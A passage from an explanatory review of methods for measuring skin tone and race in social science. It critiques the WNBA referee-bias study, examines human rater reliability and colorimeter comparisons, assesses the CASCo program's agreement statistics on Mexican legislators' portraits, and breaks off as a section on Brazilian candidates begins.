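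Colombe and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between FairFace's labels and the raters' raises questions about leaving such judgements to algorithms, but they think the gains in scale, replicability and objectivity far outweigh the drawbacks. Scale is a weak argument here, because people can easily label 574 photographs.

### Did the publicity change anything?

An effect after 2007 is evidence about the publicity only if it was absent before. In 2004 to 2006, the race estimates were 0.077 with FairFace and 0.106 with human labels, neither close to significant, and the skin tone estimate was almost exactly zero. The change between the two periods was −0.258 with FairFace (p ≈ 0.33), −0.365 with human labels (p ≈ 0.10) and −0.019 for skin tone (p = 0.030). Only the skin tone change is significant, so the claim that referees overcorrected because of the publicity depends mainly on skin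 tone.

For 2011 to 2014, both race estimates rose to about 0.21. The FairFace estimate had previously been about −0.21. The skin-tone estimate was close to zero, at 0.006. Colombe and colleagues suggest that the apparent swing towards harsher treatment is not robust because it doesn't appear in the skin-tone estimate. That is reasonable, but the FairFace estimate changed sign without a clear cause, so the earlier negative estimate could also be noise.

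The study relies on the league assigning crews without regard to the players' appearance. A check on the skin tone of each team's starting players supported this for 2007 to 2010. In 2012 and 2013, however, the starters' skin tone was significantly related to the crew's, which weakens the skin-tone result for these last seasons.

### Is skin tone the better measure?

Colombe and colleagues argue that race labels mix skin tone with other cues, such as facial features, while L* isolates skin tone. Their argument implies that the skin-tone result is the clearest because referees were responding to skin colour. They also describe the skin-tone estimate as more precise.

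The standard errors, 0.007 for skin tone and 0.144 for FairFace, are in different units, so they can't be compared directly. They can be roughly converted using the average and spread of L* in each group, assuming the values follow bell curves. Replacing an all-Black crew with an all-non-Black one increases the average Black player's L* distance from the crew by about 5 points and reduces the average non-Black player's by about 13. These changes differ by about 18 points, so a skin-tone slope of −0.020 corresponds to a race estimate of about −0.36, with a standard error of about 0.12.

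On this common scale, the estimates are −0.18 for FairFace (standard error 0.14), −0.26 for the raters (0.13) and −0.36 for skin tone (0.12). The skin tone estimate is only slightly more precise than the other two, and it is more statistically significant mainly because it is larger in magnitude. Its 95% confidence interval, about −0.60 to −0.12, contains both race estimates, so the data are compatible with a single effect that all three methods measure imperfectly.

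The size of the skin-tone effect is also uncertain. The paper reports that an increase of one standard deviation in crew distance, 4.27 points, goes with 0.085 fewer fouls per 40 minutes. But it gives an average distance of only 8.4 points, whereas a randomly paired player and referee in this sample would differ by about 14. An average of 8.4 is close to the expected distance between a referee and their own crew's average. If the paper's summary figures describe differences within crews, the standard deviation of players' distances from crews is more than 4.27 points, and the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase is larger than 0.085 fouls per 40 minutes.

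### Could the photographs explain the result?

Players whom FairFace labelled Black had an average L* of 45, and the other players averaged 64. The ranges overlap widely, with Black players running from 21 to 71 and the others from 42 to 79. Some of this overlap is real variation within each group, which a two-category label ignores, and some may come from the photographs.

The 19-point gap is equivalent to about 1.2 camera stops. One extra stop of light, if the camera did not correct for it, would raise the average Black player from 45 to 61, nearly the non-Black average. Exposure probably varies less than this across official portraits, but the method does not correct for it. The program also discards pixels whose brightest colour channel is below 89 out of 255. On a very dark or underexposed face, this removes real skin and makes the person appear lighter.

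Poor photographs would usually hide an effect rather than create one, because random errors shrink the slope, as *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) also points out. The players' measured L* has a standard deviation of 13. If the photographs add random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, a slope on L* itself shrinks to 85% of its real size, and with errors of 10 points it shrinks to about 41%. These figures apply only loosely to crew distance, which is an absolute difference, but finding an effect with a noisy measure is still a good argument in the study's favour.

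However, the study uses one photograph per person, so any error from a portrait that is too dark or too light repeats in every game. With only 45 referees in the period, those with unusually light or dark portraits could by chance also have unusual habits in calling fouls. The standard errors allow for similarities among one player's games and among the players in one game, but not among one referee's games, so the p-value of 0.003 may be too low.

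The pattern of the effect doesn't rule this out. The effect appears mainly at distances beyond roughly 10 to 15 L* points, which Colombe and colleagues interpret as favouritism towards players who look different from the referees. But a badly exposed portrait also puts a person at a large distance from most others. When the researchers estimated the effect for each referee separately, few referees showed a significant bias, and the results had no clear pattern by the referee's own skin tone. The individual estimates are imprecise, so they are only weak evidence against the skin-tone explanation.

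The number of tests also matters, because three measures in three periods give nine main estimates. If there were no real effects and the tests were independent, there would be a 37% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. A strict correction multiplies each p-value by nine. This raises the p-value for the human labels from 0.046 to 0.41, while the one for skin tone rises to 0.027 and remains significant. Multiple testing is therefore a serious objection to the result with human labels, but a weaker one to the result for skin tone.

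*Skin Tone Penalties* (2026) measured footballers' skin tone by computer and compared players who narrowly scored with those who narrowly missed. Scoring raised match ratings more for light-skinned players than for players with tan or dark skin. This supports the idea that evaluators respond to skin colour, but the bias in football favours light skin, whereas the WNBA study reports leniency towards players unlike the referees.

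Researchers could separate skin tone from race by testing whether crew distance affects fouls when the player and all three referees are Black, since race would then be constant and only skin tone would vary. But FairFace labelled the whole crew Black in only about 6% of the study's games, and the raters did so in about 9%, so the WNBA data may include too few of these games for a clear answer. A regression with both race and skin tone would use all the games, but it would favour race if L* is the noisier measure, as in the simulation by Howard and colleagues.

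## How far human raters agree with one another and with a colour meter

The two raters in the basketball study agreed almost perfectly about who was Black, but they had only two labels to choose from. Skin-tone scales have more, from six on the Fitzpatrick scale to eleven on PERLA's, and raters often choose different ones. Researchers still use these ratings to check whether a program measures skin tone correctly. Even raters who agree closely may all make the same mistake, and detecting it requires a colour meter.

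### Google's test of the Monk scale

In *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023) tested how consistently people use the ten-step Monk scale. They first made a reference set called MST-E, with 1,515 photographs and 31 videos of 19 models whose skin tones span the scale. Each model posed in varied lighting within about four hours, so their skin had no time to tan or fade. Ellis Monk, the scale's creator, chose the photograph that best showed each model's skin tone and approved its label. The researchers paired each chosen photograph with one of the same model in more difficult light.

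Five professional photographers in India and five in the United States rated both sets of pictures, about a week apart. The team had considered using dermatologists, but in a pilot the dermatologists tended to judge the skin under people's clothes, while photographers judged the skin they could see and allowed for the lighting. The Indian group's median rating was within one step of Monk's label for 89% of the pictures, and the American group's for 83%. The two groups differed significantly on three pictures. For one of the people photographed, the Indian photographers mostly chose tones 3 to 5 and the Americans 5 to 7.

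Schumann and colleagues then hired trained crowd workers in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana, and five in each country rated each picture. The median of all 25 ratings was within one step of Monk's label for 18 of the 19 photographed models, and poor lighting did not increase the average distance from his labels. Photographers therefore had no clear advantage over trained crowd workers. Ratings differed by region, which the researchers attribute to culture.

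They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the people pictured, not from the raters. It ranged from 0.90 to 0.96 within regions for the well-lit pictures and from 0.82 to 0.95 for the others. If a single rating has an intraclass correlation of *r*, the average of *k* ratings has a reliability of

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

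With *r* at 0.82, this gives 0.93 for three raters, the usual number, and 0.98 for ten.

Schumann and colleagues recommend ten ratings for each difficult picture, two from each of five regions. For well-lit pictures, one from each region is probably enough. They also suggest training annotators on MST-E and, if researchers know which region the pictures come from, hiring annotators there. By this formula, ten raters are only slightly more reliable than three, so the better reason for using ten is to cover the regions.

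The study shows that people can learn, with training, to use the scale much as its creator, Monk, does. We can't tell from it whether their ratings match the actual skin tone of the people photographed, because Monk's labels are also a person's judgements and nobody measured those people's skin with a meter.

### Agreement in the laboratory and in the field

Raters can agree closely even without much training. In *Measuring Skin Color*, Gordon, Branigan and colleagues had students, research staff and 459 online participants rate 40 stock photographs on the PERLA scale or the Massey-Martin scale, a ten-step palette common in US surveys. The intraclass correlation for a single rater was between 0.83 and 0.91. The team also rated 46 students in person and measured their forearm colour with two handheld devices. L* readings fell roughly linearly as ratings got darker.

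Agreement was lower for the White faces, probably because their skin tones varied so little. High agreement across a sample of all skin tones is therefore weak evidence of how well raters can rank White people, or any other group with a narrow range of skin tones.

Survey interviewers' ratings have been much less consistent. *Measuring Perceived Skin Color* (Abrajano, Elmendorf and Quinn, 2023) cites an analysis by Hannon and DeFina of people whom the US General Social Survey interviewed in both 2012 and 2014. The intraclass correlation between the two years' ratings was 0.45 for Black respondents and 0.08 for Latinos. Among respondents who had a different interviewer each time, it was 0.28 for Black respondents and practically zero for Latinos. The interviewers had to rate skin tone using a memorised palette, and lighting or suntans may have changed between visits.

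Abrajano and colleagues tested whether the faces a rater has just seen also affect the ratings. They asked about 900 Mechanical Turk workers, half of them Black and half White, to rate 24 photographs on the Massey-Martin scale. Each worker saw either only Black faces or only White faces in the first five positions and several later ones, and randomly chosen faces in the rest. Workers who had seen White faces rated the randomly chosen faces about half a step darker than workers who had seen Black faces did. White workers also rated Black faces about half a step darker than Black workers did. Showing the palette beside each photograph reduced neither effect.

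Even half a step could distort a study of neighbourhoods. An interviewer in a mostly White area will usually meet a Black respondent after several White ones, and so may rate that person darker than an interviewer in a mostly Black area would. Researchers who use photographs can avoid this by showing them to each rater in a different random order.

### Three annotators in a San Francisco hospital

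Cu, Dundas and colleagues (2025), in *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales*, found much less agreement than Google did. They cropped pictures of 90 patients at a veterans' hospital to show the forehead and each cheek. Three annotators rated every crop three times on both the Fitzpatrick and Monk scales.

Each annotator's repeated ratings were consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the ratings correlate, of 0.88 to 0.93. Annotators agreed with one another much less. On the Monk scale, weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.64 for one pair of annotators but 0.36 and 0.30 for the other two pairs. The results on the Fitzpatrick scale were almost the same.

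The annotators nevertheless put the patients in a similar order. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings from 0 to 1, was 0.85 on the Monk scale and 0.90 on the Fitzpatrick scale. Most likely, the third annotator rated patients consistently lighter or consistently darker than the others did. If so, a study in which everyone rates the same patients could correct most of the disagreement by subtracting each annotator's average from their ratings. When annotators rate different patients, differences in how they use the scale will look like differences in the patients' skin.

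The intraclass correlation on the Monk scale was 0.64 for the average of all three annotators (95% interval 0.02 to 0.85). By the formula above, this corresponds to about 0.37 for a single annotator. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.41, compared with 0.935 for the trained annotators of Matias and colleagues. Those annotators had detailed rules and an evenly spread sample, while the hospital patients most often placed themselves at tone 4. The crops also removed most of the scene, which may have made the lighting harder to judge.

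Cu and colleagues also report that annotators rated light-skinned patients darker, and dark-skinned patients lighter, than the patients rated themselves. Their evidence is a correlation of −0.84 on the Monk scale between the patient's own rating and the annotators' rating minus the patient's. But a strong negative correlation is almost inevitable, because the patient's rating is used to calculate both quantities. Even if the two sets of ratings were unrelated and equally spread out, the correlation would be −0.71. The patients also had no mirror or photograph to look at, so their own ratings are a poor standard for judging the annotators.

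### Ratings tested against a meter

Cook, Howard and colleagues compared ratings with meter readings in *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias* (2024). They chose four Black and four White people, half of them men and half women, with the lightest and darkest skin available in each group. They used three photographs of each person, taken on the same day with different cameras. The raters were 1,523 Asian, Black, Hispanic and White volunteers, who each saw one randomly chosen photograph of each person. Half used the Monk scale and half used a new ten-step scale, so about 250 people rated each photograph on each scale.

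The new scale, the Colorimetric Skin Tone scale, is based on 2,517 meter readings of real faces. Its swatches run in equal steps of lightness from an L* of 20 to an L* of 70. Each has the hue and colour strength typical of skin at that lightness, so that raters choose only from colours that skin actually has. The Monk scale's light swatches, by contrast, poorly matched the measured skin of the people raters assigned them to.

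On both scales, people with darker skin got darker ratings. But Black people also got darker ratings than White people whose skin measured equally light on the meter. The team used a regression to separate the effects and expressed each as the change in L* that would alter the ratings by the same amount.

| | Monk scale | New scale |
|---|---|---|
| L* points equivalent to one step | 8.5 | 6.1 |
| Black rather than White person pictured, in steps | 2.1 | 2.2 |
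| The same, in L* points | 17.6 | 13.3 |
| White rather than Black rater, in L* points | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Darkest rather than lightest camera, in L* points | 5.1 | 5.7 |

The race of the person pictured therefore shifted ratings by the equivalent of 13 to 18 L* points. Cook and colleagues also include the rater's race by comparing a White person rated by a Black rater with a Black person rated by a White rater, which gives a difference of 15 to 20 points. Both figures are large, since skin lightness varied by only about 40 points among the people they measured.

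The new scale was more sensitive to skin lightness and gave more consistent ratings, but it did not reduce the racial shift when measured in steps. The shift is smaller in L* points only because each step of the new scale covers less lightness. A researcher who switches to it can still expect raters to place a Black person and a White person with equally light skin about two steps apart.

These figures come from only eight faces, so the size of the shift is less certain than it appears. The regression estimates six quantities from those eight people: a baseline and the effects of lightness, hue, colour strength, race and gender. Having hundreds of raters makes the average rating of each face precise, but it doesn't show how other Black and White faces would compare. Still, the sample included two pairs, each of a Black person and a White person with similar meter readings, and raters of every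 race rated the White person in each pair lighter.

Raters allowed for bad exposure better than a program that averages skin pixels would. The same people's faces were about 23 L* points darker in pictures from the darkest camera than in those from the lightest, and such a program would record the whole difference. The raters' scores changed by the equivalent of only 5 to 6 points, so they had corrected for about three-quarters of it, probably by using the rest of the picture to judge the light.

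Human ratings may therefore be better for comparing people of the same race in pictures from many cameras, because they remove most of the exposure error and the racial shift in the ratings affects everyone similarly. A computed score may be better for comparing average skin tone between races, provided the cameras do not expose Black and White faces differently, because random exposure errors tend to cancel out in a large sample and the racial shift in human ratings does not.

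### Why hiring more raters does not remove the shift

Raters differ from one another partly at random, and averaging reduces that part. It does not reduce an error that they share. If *b* is the shared error, σ is the standard deviation of individual raters around their common average, and *n* is the number of raters, the expected squared error of the average is

*b*² + σ²/*n*

If individual ratings have a standard deviation (σ) of 8 L* points, the random error of their average is 2.5 points with ten raters and 0.5 with 250. Adding raters does not reduce a shared difference of 13 to 18 points in how they rate equally light Black and White people.

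A more diverse group of raters would reduce a shared bias only if some of them erred in the opposite direction. Cook and colleagues found that Asian, Black, Hispanic and White raters all shifted their ratings in the same direction. They contrast this finding with Schumann and colleagues' suggestion that more raters, and more diverse ones, can overcome bias. Google's advice is still useful for reducing random and regional differences, but its reliability formula counts an error shared by all raters as agreement, so it cannot detect this shift.

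### How ratings can correlate 0.97 with lightness and still shift with race

Some of the best evidence in favour of human raters comes from a study by Khan, Nguyen and colleagues of how well contemporary and historical skin colour rating scales cover the range from light to dark. They used 120 portraits from the Chicago Face Database and a chart that the cosmetics company L'Oréal had developed using colour science, with 66 swatches arranged in 11 levels of lightness and six undertones. Online raters, 384 in all, chose swatches to match the skin in the portraits, and each portrait got about 128 ratings. The researchers replaced each chosen swatch with its L* (lightness) value and averaged the values for each portrait. These averages had a correlation of 0.97 with the L* of the skin in the photographs.

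Converting swatches to L* matters because many scales have uneven steps. On the PERLA palette, swatches 10 and 11 are equally light, but swatches 5 and 6 are 15 L* points apart. Two raters who differ by one step on that palette may therefore have chosen equally light colours or colours that differ greatly in lightness.

The study's conditions favoured a high correlation. All the portraits had the same lighting, and the researchers measured L* from the photographs in Adobe Photoshop rather than from the people with a meter, so the ratings and L* values were based on the same images. Khan and colleagues also warn that researchers who collect only one rating per person should not expect one this high.

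The correlation is nevertheless compatible with a large racial shift. Suppose raters see Black people as 7 L* points darker than the meter does, and White people as 7 points lighter:

| Person | Meter L* | Average rating, converted to L* |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 30 | 23 |
| Black | 40 | 33 |
| Black | 50 | 43 |
| White | 50 | 57 |
| White | 60 | 67 |
| White | 70 | 77 |

The two people with an L* of 50 have ratings 14 points apart, yet the correlation between the columns is 0.97. The Black people in this example are darker on average, so lowering their ratings and raising the White people's mostly spreads the ratings over a wider range. This hardly changes the correlation, but it increases the average difference between the groups from 20 points to 34.

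The ratings that Khan and colleagues collected were stretched in this way. The slope for predicting the photograph's L* from the average rating was 0.61, compared with 0.67 in the invented example. A one-point difference in average rating therefore went with a 0.61-point difference in L*, and the ratings were about 1.6 times as spread out as the L* values. Raters mostly saw Black people as darker than the software measured, and Asian, Latino and White people as lighter.

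Their data cannot prove that race caused the stretching, because raters might exaggerate the difference between any light face and any dark one, whatever the person's race. Separating these explanations requires many people of different races with equally light skin. The portraits had too little overlap for this, since the L* of the White faces covered a range of only about 10 points. The eight people Cook and colleagues chose had some overlap, but eight is a very small number of faces.

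### Do racial cues themselves change the ratings?

Experiments can test more directly whether racial cues affect how light a face looks, by changing the cue while holding the skin constant. Lyngs, Cohen and colleagues, in *Hearing in color*, describe an American study by Levin and Banaji (2006) in which people saw faces of identical brightness as lighter when the features were typically White than when they were typically Black.

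Garcia and Abascal (2016), in *Colored Perceptions*, varied the names shown with faces and left the faces unchanged. They chose ten faces that Americans were about equally likely to call White or Hispanic, and randomly gave each one a Hispanic or a non-Hispanic name, such as Margarita or Margaret. Then 560 Mechanical Turk workers rated the faces' skin tone on an 11-tone palette that appeared just below each picture. The average rating was 3.71 with a Hispanic name and 3.45 with a non-Hispanic one. The effect was more than twice as large for men's faces as for women's.

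Garcia and Abascal describe the difference of 0.26 as about a quarter of people rating the same face one tone darker. This only illustrates the average, because each worker saw each face under only one name. The same average could also come from an eighth of people rating the face two tones darker. The experiment does show that the name caused the difference, because each worker saw a name chosen at random. However, the researchers could not separate race from class, because people also associated the Hispanic names with lower social class.

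The effect is much smaller than the two-step shift Cook and colleagues found. The palette came from the L'Oréal chart, where neighbouring tones are 5 to 8 L* points apart, so 0.26 tones is only 1 or 2 points. A name is a weaker cue than a whole face, and many workers did not guess the race the name suggested. Some of the larger shift may also come from other differences among the eight faces. The experiments are good evidence that racial cues change how people see skin, but the claim that race shifts ratings by 13 to 18 points needs testing on many more faces.

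### The same faces in Japan, Sweden and the United States

Racial labels may also depend on who the raters are. Osanami Törngren, Nyström and Moriuchi (2026), in *What is socially constructed about race?*, showed the same 24 faces from the Chicago Face Database to 80 students in Japan, Sweden and the United States. The people pictured had identified as Asian, Black, Latino or White, but the students could also choose Middle Eastern or mixed. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the person's self-identified race.

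| Students in | Asian | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 87 | 55 | 33 | 96 |
| Sweden | 93 | 78 | 47 | 97 |
| United States | 92 | 81 | 52 | 93 |

Students in all three countries mostly agreed on the Asian and White faces. Japanese students matched the self-identified race of Black faces much less often than American students did, and labelled 22.5% of them Latino. Swedish students labelled 42% of Latino faces Middle Eastern, compared with about a quarter in each of the other countries. Osanami Törngren and colleagues point out that Brazilians are one of Japan's largest minorities and that many people in Sweden have Syrian or Iraqi backgrounds. Students may have chosen the categories they knew from daily life.

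The sample was only 21 students in the United States and 22 in Japan, so the exact percentages could easily change. The researchers had also left out faces that earlier American raters considered untypical of their group, so agreement on ordinary photographs would probably be lower. However, nobody pictured had identified as Middle Eastern or mixed, so every student who chose one of those options counted as a mismatch, which would have lowered the measured agreement.

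The students also rated skin colour, and their ratings of Asian, Black and Latino faces differed between countries. It is hard to tell which country's students rated the faces as darker, because the paper describes 1 as the dark end of the scale in one place and the light end in another.

Labels from American raters could therefore be the wrong benchmark for a study of how Swedish employers treat job applicants, even if those raters all agreed.

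### When a rater's error is the right measure

Whether the racial shift counts as an error depends on what the study is about. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, can overestimate it in people with dark skin. Researchers testing these devices should measure skin tone with a meter, because pigment affects the light. But employers and police officers judge skin tone by eye. If they see a Black person as darker than a White person with equally light skin, ratings from people who make the same mistake may predict their behaviour better than meter readings.

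Gordon and colleagues found some support for this. One group of online participants rated the skin tone of people in photographs, and another group judged how likely those people were to experience discrimination. The second group thought that people whom the first group rated as darker were more likely to face discrimination in getting a job or to be arrested after a traffic stop. Most of the correlations between the two groups' ratings were above 0.8, though the study measured expected rather than actual discrimination.

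The choice of measure also affects how much discrimination a study attributes to skin tone and how much to race. Suppose an outcome depends on how light a person looks and also directly on race:

outcome = β × perceived lightness + γ × (person is White)

If raters see White people as *s* points lighter than equally light Black people, perceived lightness equals the meter reading plus *s* for White people. Substituting this gives

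outcome = β × meter reading + (γ + β*s*) × (person is White)

A regression with meter readings still estimates β, the effect of each point of lightness, correctly, but it adds β*s* to the effect of race. If each point of perceived lightness raises the chance of an interview by 0.5 percentage points and *s* is 14, the estimated effect of race is 7 percentage points larger. Arguably this is not a mistake, since the employer sees the lighter skin only because the applicant looks White. But two studies of the same employers, one using a meter and the other using raters, could reach different conclusions about colour discrimination even if both measured well.

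The same problem arises when researchers score a program against human ratings. A program that measured pigment perfectly would give the same score to the two people with an L* of 50 in the example above. The raters put them 14 points apart, so the program would appear wrong about both. A program trained on human ratings could learn to copy the raters' shift. Matias and colleagues trained theirs on whole face images, so it can use facial features as well as skin colour. On a measure that gives more weight to the rarer tones, it was within one step of the human label about 90% of the time. They had told their annotators to ignore race, but without meter readings they could not check whether the annotators had done so.

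A study of how others perceive people's race or skin tone should therefore choose raters who resemble the people making the decisions, and show the raters similar information to what those people see. For example, if employers see a name on an application, raters who see only a photograph will miss any information the name adds.

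## Mexican legislators: a skin-tone program against 367 survey respondents

Rejón (2025), in *Automated transcoloration?*, tested whether a program can replace human raters, since recruiting suitable ones takes time and money. The program, CASCo, and a group of survey respondents each matched 3,000 official portraits of members of Mexico's Chamber of Deputies to the PERLA palette, which runs from 1 (darkest) to 11 (lightest). The program and the respondents rarely chose the same colour. Rejón still concludes that they agree on the general direction and that the program is a valid substitute for people, but the study's statistics support this conclusion much less than the paper suggests.

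### Two scores for each portrait

CASCo, the Classification Algorithm for Skin Color, is free software that Rejón developed with Chenglong Ma. It finds the face, selects the skin pixels and groups them by k-means clustering, as the children's-book program does. But by default it makes only two groups and uses both. It then picks the palette colour closest to the colour it detected.

*An easy-to-use library for skin tone classification*, the documentation on PyPI, shows a portrait in which 67% of the skin is a light brown with a lightness (L*) of about 66, and 33% is a darker brown with an L* of about 40. The light brown alone would be closest to palette colour 7 (L* 68), but the darker third lowers the result, so CASCo gives the face a 6 (L* 54). If that third is shadow, the score is one step too dark.

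Early versions of the program also sometimes mistook shirts, collars and necks for faces. According to PyPI, later versions reduce this problem by ignoring any detected face that is less than 15% skin by area. Such mistakes should be rarer in the legislators' portraits, which all have a white background and similar lighting.

The human scores came from an online survey that RacismoMX, a Mexican anti-racist organisation, shared on social media. Respondents had to have lived in Mexico for at least ten years. Each saw up to 50 portraits, one at a time, and picked the palette colour that matched the face. There were 367 responses, some incomplete, and each portrait got three to seven ratings. Rejón averaged each portrait's ratings and, according to the paper, rounded the average to a whole number.

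Rejón expected the two scores to differ because hair, lips, gender, clothes and jewellery also influence people's ratings. In "money whitening", for example, people see someone who appears wealthy as lighter. CASCo does not use these cues, so Rejón attributes every difference between the scores to them, but shadows, respondents' screens and ordinary disagreement between raters can also cause differences.

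### The agreement statistics

Rejón calculated eight statistics, some of them in two versions:

| Statistic | Result |
|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 5.2% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.015 |
| Cohen's kappa, quadratic weights | 0.245 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.227 |
| Lin's concordance coefficient | 0.375 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.491 |
| Kendall's W, corrected for ties | 0.7455 |
| Fleiss' kappa, ordinal and quadratic weights | 0.252 and 0.270 |
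| Gwet's AC2, ordinal and quadratic weights | 0.727 and 0.791 |

The Spearman correlation compares only the order in which the program and the respondents rank the legislators.

Rejón acknowledges that the first six results show at most moderate agreement, but argues that the last three statistics suit the data better and show high agreement. Two of those three do not show high agreement.

In the paper's table, Fleiss' kappa is 0.252 with ordinal weights and 0.270 with quadratic weights, both only "fair" on the scale Rejón uses. The paper's text instead gives kappa as 0.934 and 0.959, but those figures are the observed agreement before any correction for chance.

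Kendall's W adds no new information. When there are only two sets of scores, it is the Spearman correlation moved onto a scale from 0 to 1:

W = (1 + Spearman correlation) / 2 = (1 + 0.491) / 2 = 0.7455

Two unrelated sets of scores would have a W of about 0.5, which counts as "moderate" on the same scale. The evidence for high agreement therefore comes from AC2.

### Why AC2 is so high

AC2 and Fleiss' kappa correct for chance with the same formula as Cohen's kappa. They start from the same observed agreement but estimate chance differently. These are the figures with quadratic weights:

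| | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.959 | 0.943 | 0.270 |
| Gwet's AC2 | 0.959 | 0.801 | 0.791 |

Observed agreement is high because the weights give nearly full credit for small errors. On an eleven-colour scale, a score one step off counts as 0.99, two steps off as 0.96 and three steps off as 0.91. A program that was wrong by two steps on every portrait would have an observed agreement of 0.96, about the same as CASCo's.

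Fleiss' kappa estimates chance agreement by pairing scores at random from all those that the program and the respondents gave. Most of these scores are near the middle of the palette, so random pairs have an average agreement of 0.943. AC2 instead assumes that guesses are spread evenly across the whole palette, including colours that hardly any legislator has. Two colours picked this way have an average agreement of about 0.80, so AC2 compares CASCo's agreement with the respondents against a much lower chance level.

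AC2's estimate of chance agreement is also lower when most scores fall in a few categories. This is meant to offset kappa's tendency to be low when one category dominates, but it can also give a useless program a high score. Suppose people give 40% of legislators a 7, another 40% a 6 or an 8, and the rest a 5 or a 9. A program that gave everyone a 7 could not distinguish between legislators, but it would have an AC2 of about 0.98, compared with a weighted kappa of 0.

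For research on skin tone, the program has to identify which legislators are lighter or darker, so its scores should at least do much better than the same scores in random order. Fleiss' kappa tests this more directly, and by that measure CASCo does only modestly better than random order. Rejón also adopts a rule of disregarding coefficients below 0.667 and drawing only tentative conclusions from those below 0.8, so even AC2 would justify only a tentative conclusion.

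The Spearman correlation of 0.491 is the best guide to whether the program and the respondents agree on which legislators have darker skin. If the scores roughly follow bell curves, they would put a random pair of legislators in the same order about two times in three, compared with half the time by chance.

Inconsistent human ratings probably explain part of this, but Rejón does not report how well the respondents agreed with one another. If they were as inconsistent as the San Francisco hospital's annotators, whose ratings had an intraclass correlation of about 0.37, the average of three to seven ratings would have a reliability of 0.64 to 0.80. A perfect program could still reach a correlation of 0.80 to 0.90 with that average, so inconsistency of that size would not fully explain a correlation of 0.491.

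### Did the program score everyone darker?

If the program's scores were always darker than people's by the same amount, or always lighter, exact matches would be rare even if the two rankings were similar.

The published coefficients make it possible to estimate the offset roughly. Let *D* be the average squared difference between a portrait's two scores, *V* the sum of the variances of the two sets of scores, and *g* the difference between their averages. Then

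Lin's coefficient = 1 − *D* / (*V* + *g*²)

Fleiss' kappa with quadratic weights = 1 − *D* / (*V* + *g*²/2)

With no offset, the two would be equal. They are 0.375 and 0.270, so *V* + *g*² is 1.60*D* and *V* + *g*²/2 is 1.37*D*. That makes *g*² about 0.46*D*, so the offset would account for nearly half of the squared disagreement. The observed agreement of 0.959 implies that *D* is about 4.1 if the scores span all eleven colours, or 2.6 if they span nine, which puts the offset between 1.1 and 1.4 steps.

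This estimate is provisional because the published results do not all fit together. Cohen's kappa with quadratic weights should be almost identical to Lin's coefficient when both use the same scores, but the paper reports 0.245 for kappa and 0.375 for Lin's coefficient. Exact agreement is also surprisingly low, at 5.2%. With an offset of this size and differences that follow a bell curve, about one portrait in five or six should match exactly. Rejón may have calculated exact agreement from the averages before rounding them. An average of 7.3 can never match a whole number, so the 5.2% would then make the program look worse than it is. Rejón has published the data, so other researchers can check this.

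These coefficients also cannot show whether the program scored legislators lighter or darker than people did. The best evidence on this comes from a different sample. *Quality or Complexion?* (Rejón and Bárcena, 2025) used CASCo and two Mexican coders to score 992 candidates in Mexico's 2024 election. The program's scores ranged from 4 to 9 and the coders' from 5 to 11. For the governing coalition's candidates, CASCo's most common colours were 6 and 7, while the coders' were 8 and 9. The program probably scored the legislators darker than people did too, but this has not been established.

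Rejón and Bárcena think the coders gave lighter scores mostly because they responded to more than skin. Shadows, as in the documentation's example, and the palette itself could also contribute. In the version CASCo uses, colours 8 and 9 are almost equally light (L* values of 82 and 81) and differ mainly in hue. Colour 8 is yellower, with a hue angle of about 76°, and colour 9 is redder, at about 38°. The program therefore chooses between them largely by hue, while people may assume that 9 is a step lighter than 8.

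The standard errors for colour 8 in Rejón and Bárcena's regressions are unusually large, which suggests that CASCo gave very few candidates that score. Yet 8 was the coders' most common score in the governing coalition. The offset between CASCo and the coders therefore probably varies across the palette, so subtracting the same number from every score would not fully remove it.

### Comparing levels and comparing ranks

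An offset matters most when a study compares CASCo's scores with scores that people gave. CASCo gave none of the 3,000 legislators either of the two lightest colours, but about 7% of people in a 2016 national survey had one of them. This is more likely because the program hardly ever gives those colours than because the lightest-skinned Mexicans are missing from the chamber.

Comparisons over time have a similar problem if the offset changes with the lighting or camera. CASCo rated the legislatures elected in 2012 and 2015 as lighter-skinned than those before and after them. If the survey respondents' scores do not show the same pattern, differences between the official photo albums may explain CASCo's result.

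A constant offset does not affect a regression that compares legislators with one another, because it leaves the differences between them unchanged, but the weak correlation can shrink the estimated slope. If the respondents' averages perfectly measured how people see the legislators, and the program's errors were random, a slope estimated from CASCo's scores would be 0.491², or 24%, of its true size. The shrinkage is probably less severe, since some of the errors are in the human ratings.

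In the study of candidates, Rejón and Bárcena found that each step lighter on the coders' scale was associated with a vote share 0.74 percentage points higher (p = 0.005), while CASCo's scores had no significant relationship with vote share. The two tests differed slightly, because the researchers estimated a single slope for the coders' scores but treated each CASCo colour as a separate category. Still, the estimates for CASCo colours 5 to 9 were 2.7, 2.2, 2.3, 1.5 and 2.5 points relative to colour 4, with no upward trend, so a single slope would probably have been close to zero.

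A researcher who used only CASCo would have missed the relationship, so the program was not a good substitute for human raters in this case. But this does not prove that the coders' scores were the better measure of skin tone. The coders may have been influenced by clothing or other signs of class that are related to vote share for reasons other than skin tone. Mexican ballots also do not show photographs, and neither measure predicted which candidates won.

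Rejón also recommends using human ratings alongside the program whenever possible, which is better than replacing human ratings with the program. Researchers could have people rate only a random subsample of the portraits and then apply the correction described for US officials, which also works for numerical scores.

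## Brazilian candidates: a machine's skin-tone score, employers' labels and self-declared race

Brazil's election candidates submit an official photograph each time they run, and many run more than once. Comparing skin-tone scores from several photographs of one person can show how much of a score comes from the picture rather than the skin. *Perceptions of Race in the Labor Market* (Sant’Anna, Sardoschau and Schmeißer, 2026) uses these photographs to study wages. It has three labels for each of about 330,000 workers: the race the employer recorded, the race the worker declared as a candidate, and a skin-tone score computed from the worker's photographs.

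### Where the three labels come from

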